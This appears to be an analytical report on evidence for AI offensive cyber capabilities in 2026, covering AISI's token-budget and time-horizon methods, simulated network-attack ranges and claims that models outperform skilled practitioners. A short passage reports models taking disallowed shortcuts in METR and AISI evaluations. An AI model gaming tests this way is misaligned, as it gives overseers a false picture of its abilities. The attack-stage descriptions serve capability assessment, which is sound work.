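In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* showed that extra tokens substantially helped the newest models. Before 2026, testers had mostly assumed otherwise, since models tended to lose track of their work or repeat their mistakes. AISI worked with Irregular, an AI security company, and each ran some of its private tests on models released up to November 2025. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

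Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings, so another gain of the same size would take about a billion tokens. Small improvements on the hardest tasks therefore require much larger budgets.

However, AISI paid only about $10 per attempt on average at the limit of 50 million tokens, and always less than $60. This is some of the best public evidence for the joint statement's claim of "lower cost", since an hour of an experienced specialist's time usually costs more than $10. To allow for failed attempts, Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 per attempt and one success in five, each success costs $50. AISI's figures predate Mythos Preview, and it published no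 prices for its tests of that model in April or May.

A model's score also depends on its harness. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's harness, including its instructions and access to tools, and the success rate rose by nearly 10 points. AISI's best harness also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed. AISI's standard tests use a plain harness, so a determined user could probably get more out of the same model than the published scores suggest.

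### From success rates to time horizons

A success rate depends on the mix of tasks. If AISI added twenty easy tasks to its suite, every model's score would rise even though no model had improved. A time horizon avoids this problem by relating success to the difficulty of each task, measured as the time a human expert would need. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the method for software tasks in March 2025. AISI applies it to its capture-the-flag tasks in five steps.

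1. Estimate how long each task would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
2. Run the model several times on every task and record how often it succeeds. For this purpose AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, whatever the difficulty.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The chance is high for short tasks and falls as they get longer.
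4. Find the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. That length is the model's 80% time horizon.
5. Plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve, which gives the time the horizon takes to double.

In the third step, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. In its usual form, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human a time t is

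1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. It is 80% when (t/h)^k equals one quarter. The 80% horizon is therefore always shorter than the 50% horizon, and k determines how much shorter. If k is 1, it is a quarter as long, and if k is two-thirds, an eighth.

In METR's own results, the time horizon at 80% success is about an eighth of the horizon at 50%. METR's Frontier Risk Report, as cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, put the best public models of February and March 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%. The report came out four days after the joint statement. Both figures describe the same models on the same tasks, so anyone comparing horizons from different groups has to check the success threshold first.

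AISI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, to show how to read a horizon. It estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite. The 16 minutes measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model takes to do them. METR reports that models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

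A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so an 80% horizon also does not mean that the model has an 80% chance at each task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

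### Two doubling times

A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. AISI's November 2025 estimate of an 8-month doubling time means growth of about 2.8-fold a year, and its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months means about 5.9-fold. Over two years, the slower rate produces 8-fold growth and the faster one about 34-fold. A 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and to a little over an hour and a half at the faster one.

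Only the slower rate was public for most of this period. The February figure was an internal estimate until AISI published it on 13 May, two days before the joint statement.

AISI described the change from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration, but the two estimates also cover different periods. The evidence AISI set out in December 2025 for the 8-month estimate ran from early 2023, when the best models could manage tasks of less than ten minutes, to mid-2025, when they could manage tasks of more than an hour. That estimate used a 50% threshold and experts' estimates of how long the tasks take humans. AISI called it an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. The February estimate of 4.7 months starts in late 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

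Starting the calculation in a later year can shorten the doubling time considerably, even when nothing else changes. METR (2026) used one set of results for software tasks and got a doubling time of 131 days starting from 2023 and 89 days starting from 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration between November and February therefore probably comes from leaving out the years before reasoning models. AISI's shorter figure could still be right, because those years are a poor guide to what came next if reasoning models changed the pace.

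The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range means 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold growth in a year, which is a reason not to use these figures for long forecasts. AISI wrote that the curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. The suite had six tasks that would take a human eight hours or more. Limited to 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and also completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and two models released in the same month are not enough evidence to decide.

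These perfect scores are hard to reconcile with the 73% that Mythos Preview scored on expert-level tasks in April, with a budget twenty times as large. AISI did not comment on the difference. One likely reason is that AISI had since received the newer and stronger checkpoint. Another is that the longest tasks may not be the expert-level ones, since a long task may consist of many fairly routine steps and a short one may depend on a technique that few people know. AISI warned that models struggle with some tasks that humans finish quickly, and easily complete others that humans find hard.

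### Where the method ran out

The curve can show the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80% only if the rate begins to drop within the suite. The longest task in AISI's suite would take a human 12 hours. A model that completes every task might have a horizon of 15 hours or 150, and both would fit the results about equally well.

AISI showed this uncertainty by recalculating each horizon 1,000 times, each time with a random selection of the tasks and attempts. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the upper end of the resulting range was very high. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. It kept the limit partly for that reason and partly to compare new models with old ones. The May horizons are therefore better evidence of progress between models than of the most any one model can do.

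Six tasks are also very few. A different six might have included one or two that the models could not do, and the horizons would have been shorter. Or they might all have been easy for AI, as AISI's six may be.

The human completion times are another weakness. Nearly two-thirds of them are based on experts' estimates, and AISI had only a few timed attempts at the six longest tasks. Experts also work at different speeds, so a faster group would have made every task look shorter.

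If AISI's time estimates were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would stay the same. If AISI had overestimated only the length of the long tasks, however, progress would look faster than it was, because the horizons of the newest models depend mostly on those tasks. The claim of a recent jump also depends most on the long tasks, for which there is the least evidence.

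METR's human experts have an average of about five years of relevant experience, although those who attempted the cyber security tasks have less than those who attempted the software tasks. METR estimates the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. It thinks these estimates are probably too long, because the experts lack the background knowledge they would have in their own jobs. METR suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in 2 hours. For the same reason, a time horizon is a doubtful guide to how a model compares with a security specialist who knows a bank's systems well.

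### The estimates by METR and Lyptus Research

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. From METR's results, AISI calculated that the 80% horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Both are close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks.

METR reached the same limit as AISI slightly earlier. Of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, it had timed humans on only five. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do almost everything in it. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May, a week before the joint statement, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

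The other comparison, from Lyptus Research, covers offensive cyber security in particular and grew out of work by Sean Peters. In June 2025, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five existing benchmarks and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months and was only 6 minutes for the best models. Peters acknowledged limitations, including that each model had a single attempt. Peters describes Lyptus as a not-for-profit AI safety research group in Australia and says its newer study is grounded in work with ten professional security practitioners.

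The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises the newer study, which used 291 tasks and a 50% threshold. The newest leading models it covered were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026. Both had a horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

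The token budget made a large difference here as well. When Lyptus raised it fivefold, to 10 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

| Estimate | Period | Success threshold | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | From early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
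| METR, software, as calculated by AISI | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| METR, software, January 2026 | From 2024 | 50% | 89 days | about 17-fold |
| Lyptus, cyber, reported by The Decoder | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

The threshold greatly affects the length of a horizon but has much less effect on the doubling time. AISI's November estimate was 8 months at both thresholds, and METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%. The differences in the table therefore come more from the tasks, the models and the starting dates. METR's figure of 89 days also predates its March 2026 correction of a mistake that had affected its measurements.

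The horizons themselves are much harder to compare. Lyptus estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about three hours on offensive cyber tasks, while METR's data, according to Metavert, give it about 12 hours on a suite of mostly software tasks. Both use a 50% threshold. Opus 4.6 may be worse at cyber security than at programming, but differences in the token budgets and in the people who supplied the human times could also produce a gap like this.

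The three groups agree that horizons have been doubling in well under a year. They used largely different tasks, which gives the finding some support, but their results are not fully independent because AISI and Lyptus both took their method from METR and all three tested many of the same models. Lyptus also took some of its tasks from public benchmarks, so the models' training data may have included some of the solutions. A summary by 4o4 AI lists seven of these benchmarks, including CyberGym. Lyptus had only ten people for 291 tasks, so many of its human times are probably estimates, as many of AISI's are.

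Lyptus's study did not cover Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. As of 15 May, the only evidence that those two models had broken the trend in cyber tasks came from AISI.

### Where the measurements stand now

Around the start of July 2026, AISI re-examined how much capability its token limit had hidden by measuring success rates and time horizons at different token budgets. *More compute, more capability* put the 80% time horizon of frontier models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

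AISI's explanation is that a model needs tokens roughly in proportion to the time a human would need for the task. A fixed token budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which determine a strong model's time horizon. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit understates their ability more and makes progress look slower.

The new two-hour horizon looks low beside the May results, when Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more with the same 2.5 million tokens. AISI did not say which models it used for the figure or discuss the difference. One possible reason is that a model that fails some of the shorter tasks can have a modest horizon on the fitted curve even if it completes all the long ones. The new 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks since May, when the longest in the suite was 12 hours.

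AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, which a single trend line does not show. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of performance against token budget instead of one score, and AISI now tests models at several budgets. The time horizons published in May came from the low-budget end of that curve.

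Cheating has since become another problem for the method. In June, METR (2026) could not robustly estimate a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the estimate was about 11 hours if it counted disallowed shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its capture-the-flag scores may include successes that did not require the skill being tested.

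By late November 2026, AISI had not published a newer estimate of the cyber time horizon on its blog, although it had run other tests on later models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In May, it had said it was developing harder evaluations, starting with new cyber ranges and active defenders.

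## Simulated attacks on whole networks

A real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines and several parts of a network, which takes human experts hours, days or weeks. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, AISI gave this as its reason for testing models on cyber ranges as well as capture-the-flag tasks. Mythos Preview had completed both ranges by 15 May. This was AISI's main evidence that a model could carry out a whole attack by itself, although the networks were small and nobody was defending them.

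### Why separate skills do not add up to an attack

In a capture-the-flag task, the model can assume that the system has a weakness and that finding the flag ends the task. When it attacks a network, it has to decide which machine to try next, keep track of the passwords it has collected and notice when a route leads nowhere. Irregular, which worked with AISI on token budgets, built a benchmark to test this. According to *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to sequence them, follow a plan that branches or fix their own errors.

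Small chances of failure also add up over a long attack. A model with a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps, and one try at each, would complete all of them about 19% of the time (0.95 to the power of 32). To finish half the time, it would need a success rate of about 98% at every step.

This calculation is stricter than a real attempt, in which a model can retry a step or look for another way round. Its ability to recover from mistakes therefore matters as much as its skill at any one step. A range tests both together, which makes a failure harder to interpret. AISI acknowledged in July that when an attempt stalls, it is unclear from the record whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long operation.

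### The two ranges

The corporate network in The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The attack begins after the intruder has gained access.

The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to McFadyen and colleagues, this involves, among other things, exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing login details, moving from machine to machine and reverse engineering software. The 32 steps fall into nine milestones. The model has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing, and some others.

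Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Having fewer steps than The Last Ones does not make it easier, because the designers of each range decided what to count as a step. The attack also passes through ordinary IT systems, so a model can fail before it reaches the industrial equipment. The Last Ones is more relevant to banks and insurers because their main concern is data on office networks and servers.

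AISI has published two figures for how long a human needs to complete The Last Ones. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the ranges, gives 14 hours in its abstract. AISI's April report gives 20 hours but refers readers to that paper for details. AISI has used 20 hours since then without explaining the change. It may have revised its estimate or altered the range.

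Both figures are estimates of how long an expert would need to finish the range. The difference between them affects comparisons with people, but not how many steps a model completes. A model that finishes the range has done work that would take an expert 14 hours by the first estimate and over 40% longer by the second.

### Seven models and a growing token budget

Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before it when given the same number of tokens.

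Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill for this, only the money to let it work for longer.

Folkerts and colleagues found a log-linear relationship, like the one on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. The average number of steps is roughly

a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

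where a and b are constants for a given model, and b is the number of steps gained each time the budget grows tenfold. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and, in AISI's April results, 16 steps with 100 million. For that model b is therefore about 6, and each doubling of the budget adds a little under two steps.

If the same trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times the largest budget, or tens of billions of tokens, to complete all 32 steps on average. This is not a forecast, because the model might be unable to complete some steps at any budget. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6 with the same 100 million tokens, about as many as Opus 4.6 had gained from a tenfold increase in its budget.

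Folkerts and colleagues observed no point, up to 100 million tokens, at which extra tokens stopped helping, but they had less data at the high end. According to the notes to AISI's April chart, which appears to include the same seven models, AISI tested the two oldest models only up to 10 million tokens, and four of the other five had just five attempts each beyond that point. The evidence is good enough to show that an evaluation stopped at 10 million tokens would have missed much of what the newer models could do, but it is weaker on exactly how performance changes with the token budget.

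On the industrial range, the most recent of the seven models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no attempt got past the third step. This was still an improvement on earlier models, which had not reliably completed any step.

### The results of April and May

In AISI's April results, each model had ten attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times. Mythos Preview's average matched the best single attempt by any of the seven earlier models.

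Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in April. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the IT sections of the range.

GPT-5.5 followed at the end of April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the model had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. AISI's post of 13 May gave the figure as three of ten and did not mention the earlier one. AISI may have run the test again or rescored an attempt. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about the model.

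The May post also included results for the newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Finished The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| April | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
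| End of April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| 13 May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 13 May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

### What ten attempts can show

AISI did not publish the intervals in the last column. They come from a standard formula, the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the simplest methods. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the interval runs between the two values of

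(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For three successes in ten, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The middle of the interval comes out at about 36% and the distance to either end at about 25 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. A model that finishes the range three times in ten may therefore have a true success rate of one in nine, or of well over half.

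The interval for six successes in ten attempts is about 31% to 83%. The two intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both versions of Mythos Preview could have the same true success rate.

Comparing the two versions directly is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap, because overlapping intervals do not prove that the versions are equally good. The first version completed The Last Ones three times and the newer version six times, out of twenty attempts in total. If they were equally good and the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, the newer version would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time. The rise is therefore weak evidence of improvement on The Last Ones. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the first version had not, and this strengthens the case for a real improvement.

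The gap between Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview is much harder to attribute to chance. If the two models were equally good, all six successes would go to Mythos Preview only about once in 185 times. The data also don't show a clear difference between GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview, whether GPT-5.5 scored two or three. This supports the authorities' decision to write about frontier models in general rather than a single product.

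These calculations account only for chance variation between attempts on the same network. They leave out how much a model's success rate would vary between networks, which matters more to a bank. Even a thousand attempts on The Last Ones would not measure that. The Decoder's headline, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, was accurate, but there were only two simulations. AISI treats comparisons between models on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its much larger set of single-skill tasks, and did not use the ranges to estimate time horizons.

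### What the average number of steps adds

If only completions are counted, an attempt that stops at step 31 scores the same as one that stops at step 1. The average number of steps completed includes failed attempts, so it can distinguish between two models that never finish. On completions alone, Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o would both have scored zero, and the progress before Mythos Preview would have been invisible.

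The first version of Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten attempts. The three finished attempts account for 96 of these, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and finished none of its attempts. Mythos Preview's failed attempts therefore got only a little further than Opus 4.6's, and its higher average came mostly from the three attempts it finished.

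One possible explanation is that the route has a few very hard steps near the middle, and that a model that gets past them can usually manage the rest. The averages alone cannot confirm this, because seven attempts that average 18 steps may have stopped at quite different steps.

The average also counts all steps equally, although some take much longer than others. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that the 22 steps completed in the best early attempt would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours, leaving about 8 hours for the last ten. That is about 16 minutes per step for the first 22 and 48 minutes per step for the last ten. A model that stops after 22 steps has therefore completed more than two-thirds of the steps but less than half of the work, measured in human time.

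Completed attacks matter more than average progress for the claim in the joint statement, because only a completed attack shows that a model can do everything the attack requires. A firm planning its defences also has reason to look at average progress, because an intruder that fails to reach the database may still have stolen login details and taken control of several machines.

### What the ranges left out

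AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. A criminal would first have to get in, for example by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing system. The ranges do not test this stage, so a 60% success rate on The Last Ones is closer to the chance of taking over a similar company's network once inside than to the chance of breaking in from outside.

Real attackers sometimes have this starting point too, because someone else has already broken in. In the tests behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model used progress that a different model had already made in the same system, which saved time and money. A company that only partly repairs the damage from one intrusion could give the next intruder the same advantage.

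The ranges also had no active defenders, the people who watch a network for intruders and respond. They lacked defensive tools that many companies use, such as software that monitors each machine for suspicious behaviour. A defender who notices an attack can disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password, and the model would then have to find another route. On The Last Ones, a model could spend 100 million tokens trying one approach after another without anyone intervening.

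Models also lost no points on AISI's ranges for setting off security alerts, so the results could not show whether Mythos Preview was harder to detect than earlier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, notes that on 30 March the NCSC had described current models' attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect. The joint statement directed firms to the article containing that observation, but the NCSC wrote the article a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

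Finally, the designers of The Last Ones built a route to the database into the network, so the model had to find a path that was certain to exist. A real network may have many unplanned weaknesses, or it may have none that connect into a complete path.

All of these omissions make the ranges easier to attack than a well-run company's network. However, AISI's plain harness and its limit of 100 million tokens may have limited the models' performance.

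AISI took the missing defences into account in April when it concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of autonomously attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once the model had access to the network. AISI was not certain whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and in May it repeated that its evidence did not settle the question. The joint statement's sentence about capability does not include this qualification. AISI had not tested the model against a target like a bank with a security team on duty day and night, although some of a bank's suppliers might resemble the systems it did test.

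### Later evidence: more success on undefended networks

The results from here on appeared after the joint statement. The first qualify the finding that more tokens always help. In June, McFadyen and colleagues looked again at five models on The Last Ones to see how fast each was still improving at 100 million tokens. They counted a model as having plateaued if, at its latest rate of improvement, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point, or about a third of a step.

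Three of the five models were still improving faster than that. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high average. This may be partly because an attempt that has completed all 32 steps cannot improve any further.

Around the start of July, AISI reported that no model had completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If AISI had kept to the 10 million token budget it used for many earlier comparisons, it would have reported in April that no model could complete the attack.

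By late July, four publicly released closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, had completed The Last Ones. According to UK AISI and CAISI, the two most reliable finished six and seven of their ten attempts, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. If these were the same two models, their failed attempts averaged about 22 steps, compared with about 18 for the first Mythos Preview, so models were getting further even when they failed. Kimi K3, a Chinese model then about to become open-weight, finished one attempt in ten.

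In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced a set of open cyber ranges, not designed by AISI, that were built to be realistic and to let anyone repeat the tests. Frontier systems completed a substantial part of the tasks, including some that required them to extend an attack after getting into a network, but the study concluded that they were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". This is compatible with AISI's more favourable results, because a model can complete an attack on one particular network most of the time and still be unreliable across many.

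In July AISI's ranges still had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for triggering alerts. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise that month in which AISI engineers had models search AISI's own cloud platform for configuration mistakes. A basic commercial alerting tool flagged none of the models' activity, which is a small indication of how well such tools might detect models on a live system. This result fits poorly with the NCSC's description of noisy attacks, but searching for mistakes with the owner's permission may look much less suspicious than breaking in, and a bank would normally have more than a basic tool.

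### Later evidence: a hardened network

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the first results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far and one of a series it built in consultation with the NCSC. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, failed in every attempt.

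This result removes one of the main objections to the earlier tests, because the successful models had to find weaknesses that nobody had planted. AISI concluded that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help. It had switched off their cyber safeguards for the test, so the same models should be less likely to help members of the public with an attack.

Stronger controls make it harder to move through a network, while active defenders notice an intruder and try to stop them. Defeating the controls therefore does not show that a model can avoid detection, an ability that a bank's security team would test every day.

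*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) highlights how quickly models solved the test. A range that two models solve in every completed run cannot show which is better, or how much harder a network either could manage. AISI had predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

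The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol is the part of the result most relevant to the joint statement. OpenAI released that model after GPT-5.5, one of the two models that the Bank's governor later named. If GPT-5.6 Sol could not get through a hardened network, GPT-5.5 probably could not have done so in May either. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether Mythos Preview could have done so.

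## Whether the tests show more than a skilled practitioner could achieve

The authorities compared models with people, but did not explain in the joint statement how they drew that comparison from AISI's tests of models on tasks. A test score supports the comparison only if we also know how well a skilled practitioner would have done on the same task.

### Where the wording came from

A secondary account traces the comparison to the NCSC, which it says wrote on 30 March 2026, eight days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that some models already outperformed skilled practitioners at lower cost. The post is *Why Cyber Defenders Need to Be Ready for Frontier AI*. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* confirms that the NCSC and AISI wrote it together. The attribution of the comparison remains unconfirmed, and a detailed set of anonymous notes on the post, *Frontier AI Cyber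 Capabilities*, contains no such line.

The test results suggest that the models fell short of a skilled practitioner. According to the notes, Opus 4.6, the best model of the time, completed about half the steps of a simulated corporate attack, and no public model had finished it. Models lost track of long operations, struggled to run several processes at once, and did much worse in specialist areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The same model's results could vary widely between attempts, and its attacks set off noticeable alerts. The note-taker may have left out a sentence that said otherwise, but it would have fitted poorly with the rest.

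The other three claims are easier to trace. The notes open with the claim that frontier models are rapidly changing the "cost, speed, and scale" of cyber operations, and they put the price of a full attack attempt at about £65. They also include the argument that money is replacing expertise as the main limit on attackers. The authorities knew of the post, because they listed it as guidance for firms. If the NCSC did compare models with skilled practitioners in March, it was describing models older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the authorities' sentence would depend less on those two models than it appears to.

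The government followed with an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). In it, the technology secretary and security minister wrote that a new generation of models was "becoming capable" of work that used to need rare expertise. They said the models could find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, at a speed and scale that would have been impossible a year earlier. The ministers did not mention skilled practitioners or claim that AI made attacks cheaper.

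The joint statement a month later used "already exceeding" in place of "becoming capable". The evidence had also grown stronger by then. AISI had published results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. But none of these results came from comparing models with practitioners on the same tasks.

Kendall and Jarvis also wrote that AISI assessed frontier model capabilities to be "doubling every 4 months", compared with every 8 months before. They did not say what was doubling. AISI's estimates are of time horizons, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and doubling that length does not necessarily make a model twice as skilled or dangerous.

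The ministers' doubling time of 4 months was also shorter than the 4.7 months AISI published on 13 May. Over a year, the ministers' figure implies 8-fold growth, and AISI's implies about 5.9-fold. The ministers may have rounded the number down, or AISI may have given them an estimate that included Mythos Preview. A notice by the technology trade body techUK, carried in WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), repeated the 4-month figure a day later as a finding from AISI's latest report.

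Officials also disagreed about how large an advance Mythos Preview was. The ministers reported that AISI had found it "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any earlier model. A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services that AISI had found it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. *That Mythos Moment*, a summary of AISI's April evaluation by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, gives some support to both descriptions. It reports that Mythos Preview was broadly in line with other recent models on single-skill tasks, but stood out when it had to chain many steps together.

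How the phrase "skilled practitioner" entered the joint statement is still unknown. Stephenson Harwood reported that officials from the Bank, the FCA, HM Treasury and the NCSC began urgent discussions within days of Anthropic's announcement, so any of them could have introduced it.

### Who the practitioner is

AISI's difficulty scale suggests one meaning of "skilled practitioner", because it defines practitioners as people with 3 to 10 years of experience and places them one level below experts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. If AISI's labels are right, the model regularly solved problems that would defeat many people with five years in the job. This is the best argument for the authorities' claim about skill.

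The labels describe the experience that AISI thinks a task typically requires, not how often people with that experience succeed. The 73% therefore doesn't show how far the model is ahead of practitioners with five years' experience. Its lead would be modest if they could solve half of the expert-level tasks when given a day for each, and very large if they could solve almost none.

In the list of milestones in its December 2025 trends report, AISI wrote that models "now outperform PhD-level experts" on certain chemistry and biology tasks, but for cyber security it wrote only that models had started completing expert-level tasks. A model can complete some of the tasks that experts can do without being better than the experts.

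Time horizons do not provide the missing comparison with skilled practitioners either. METR, whose method AISI adapted, estimates a task's length only from the people who completed it. People's failures therefore do not affect the estimate, while a model's failures lower its score. This makes people look more reliable than they are, so a fair comparison might favour the models more than the published horizons do. But it might instead favour people more, because METR's human testers lacked the background knowledge they would have in their own jobs.

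A controlled comparison with people is possible, though expensive. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which AISI commissioned, reports a randomised trial in which 157 participants attempted cyber security challenges. But the trial measured how much access to AI helps lower-skilled people, and ended in January 2026, before the release of the models that prompted the authorities' warning.

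### Faster than an expert, or beyond one

Most of the evidence available in May concerned AI doing an expert's job in less time, rather than doing something no expert can do. For example, when Anthropic's researchers compared the model's time on Linux exploits with a skilled person's, they assumed that the skilled person would eventually succeed.

AISI's exercises could hardly have shown a model doing more than a skilled practitioner could. Experts built the ranges and knew a route through them, and the capture-the-flag tasks have known solutions, so a model with a perfect score has done what the designers already knew how to do. The one partial exception was the simulated industrial system, where some models found approaches that its designers had not anticipated, according to the notes on the NCSC's post. That is a sign of resourcefulness, but professional security testers also find routes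 that the owners of real systems never thought of.

Finding flaws in real software is a better test of whether the model exceeds human ability, because nobody has solved the problem beforehand. Nobody had found the OpenBSD flaw in 27 years, but that does not show that nobody could have. Mozilla had seen no bug from the model that an elite human could not have found.

A third possibility, which may be what the authorities meant, is that a model could do things that a competent, ordinary practitioner cannot, even though a few experts can. Anthropic makes this kind of claim when it says that models surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. The breadth of AISI's suite also supports this possibility. The suite spans several specialities, and few individuals are strong in all of them, so a bank that wanted this range of skills would normally hire several people.

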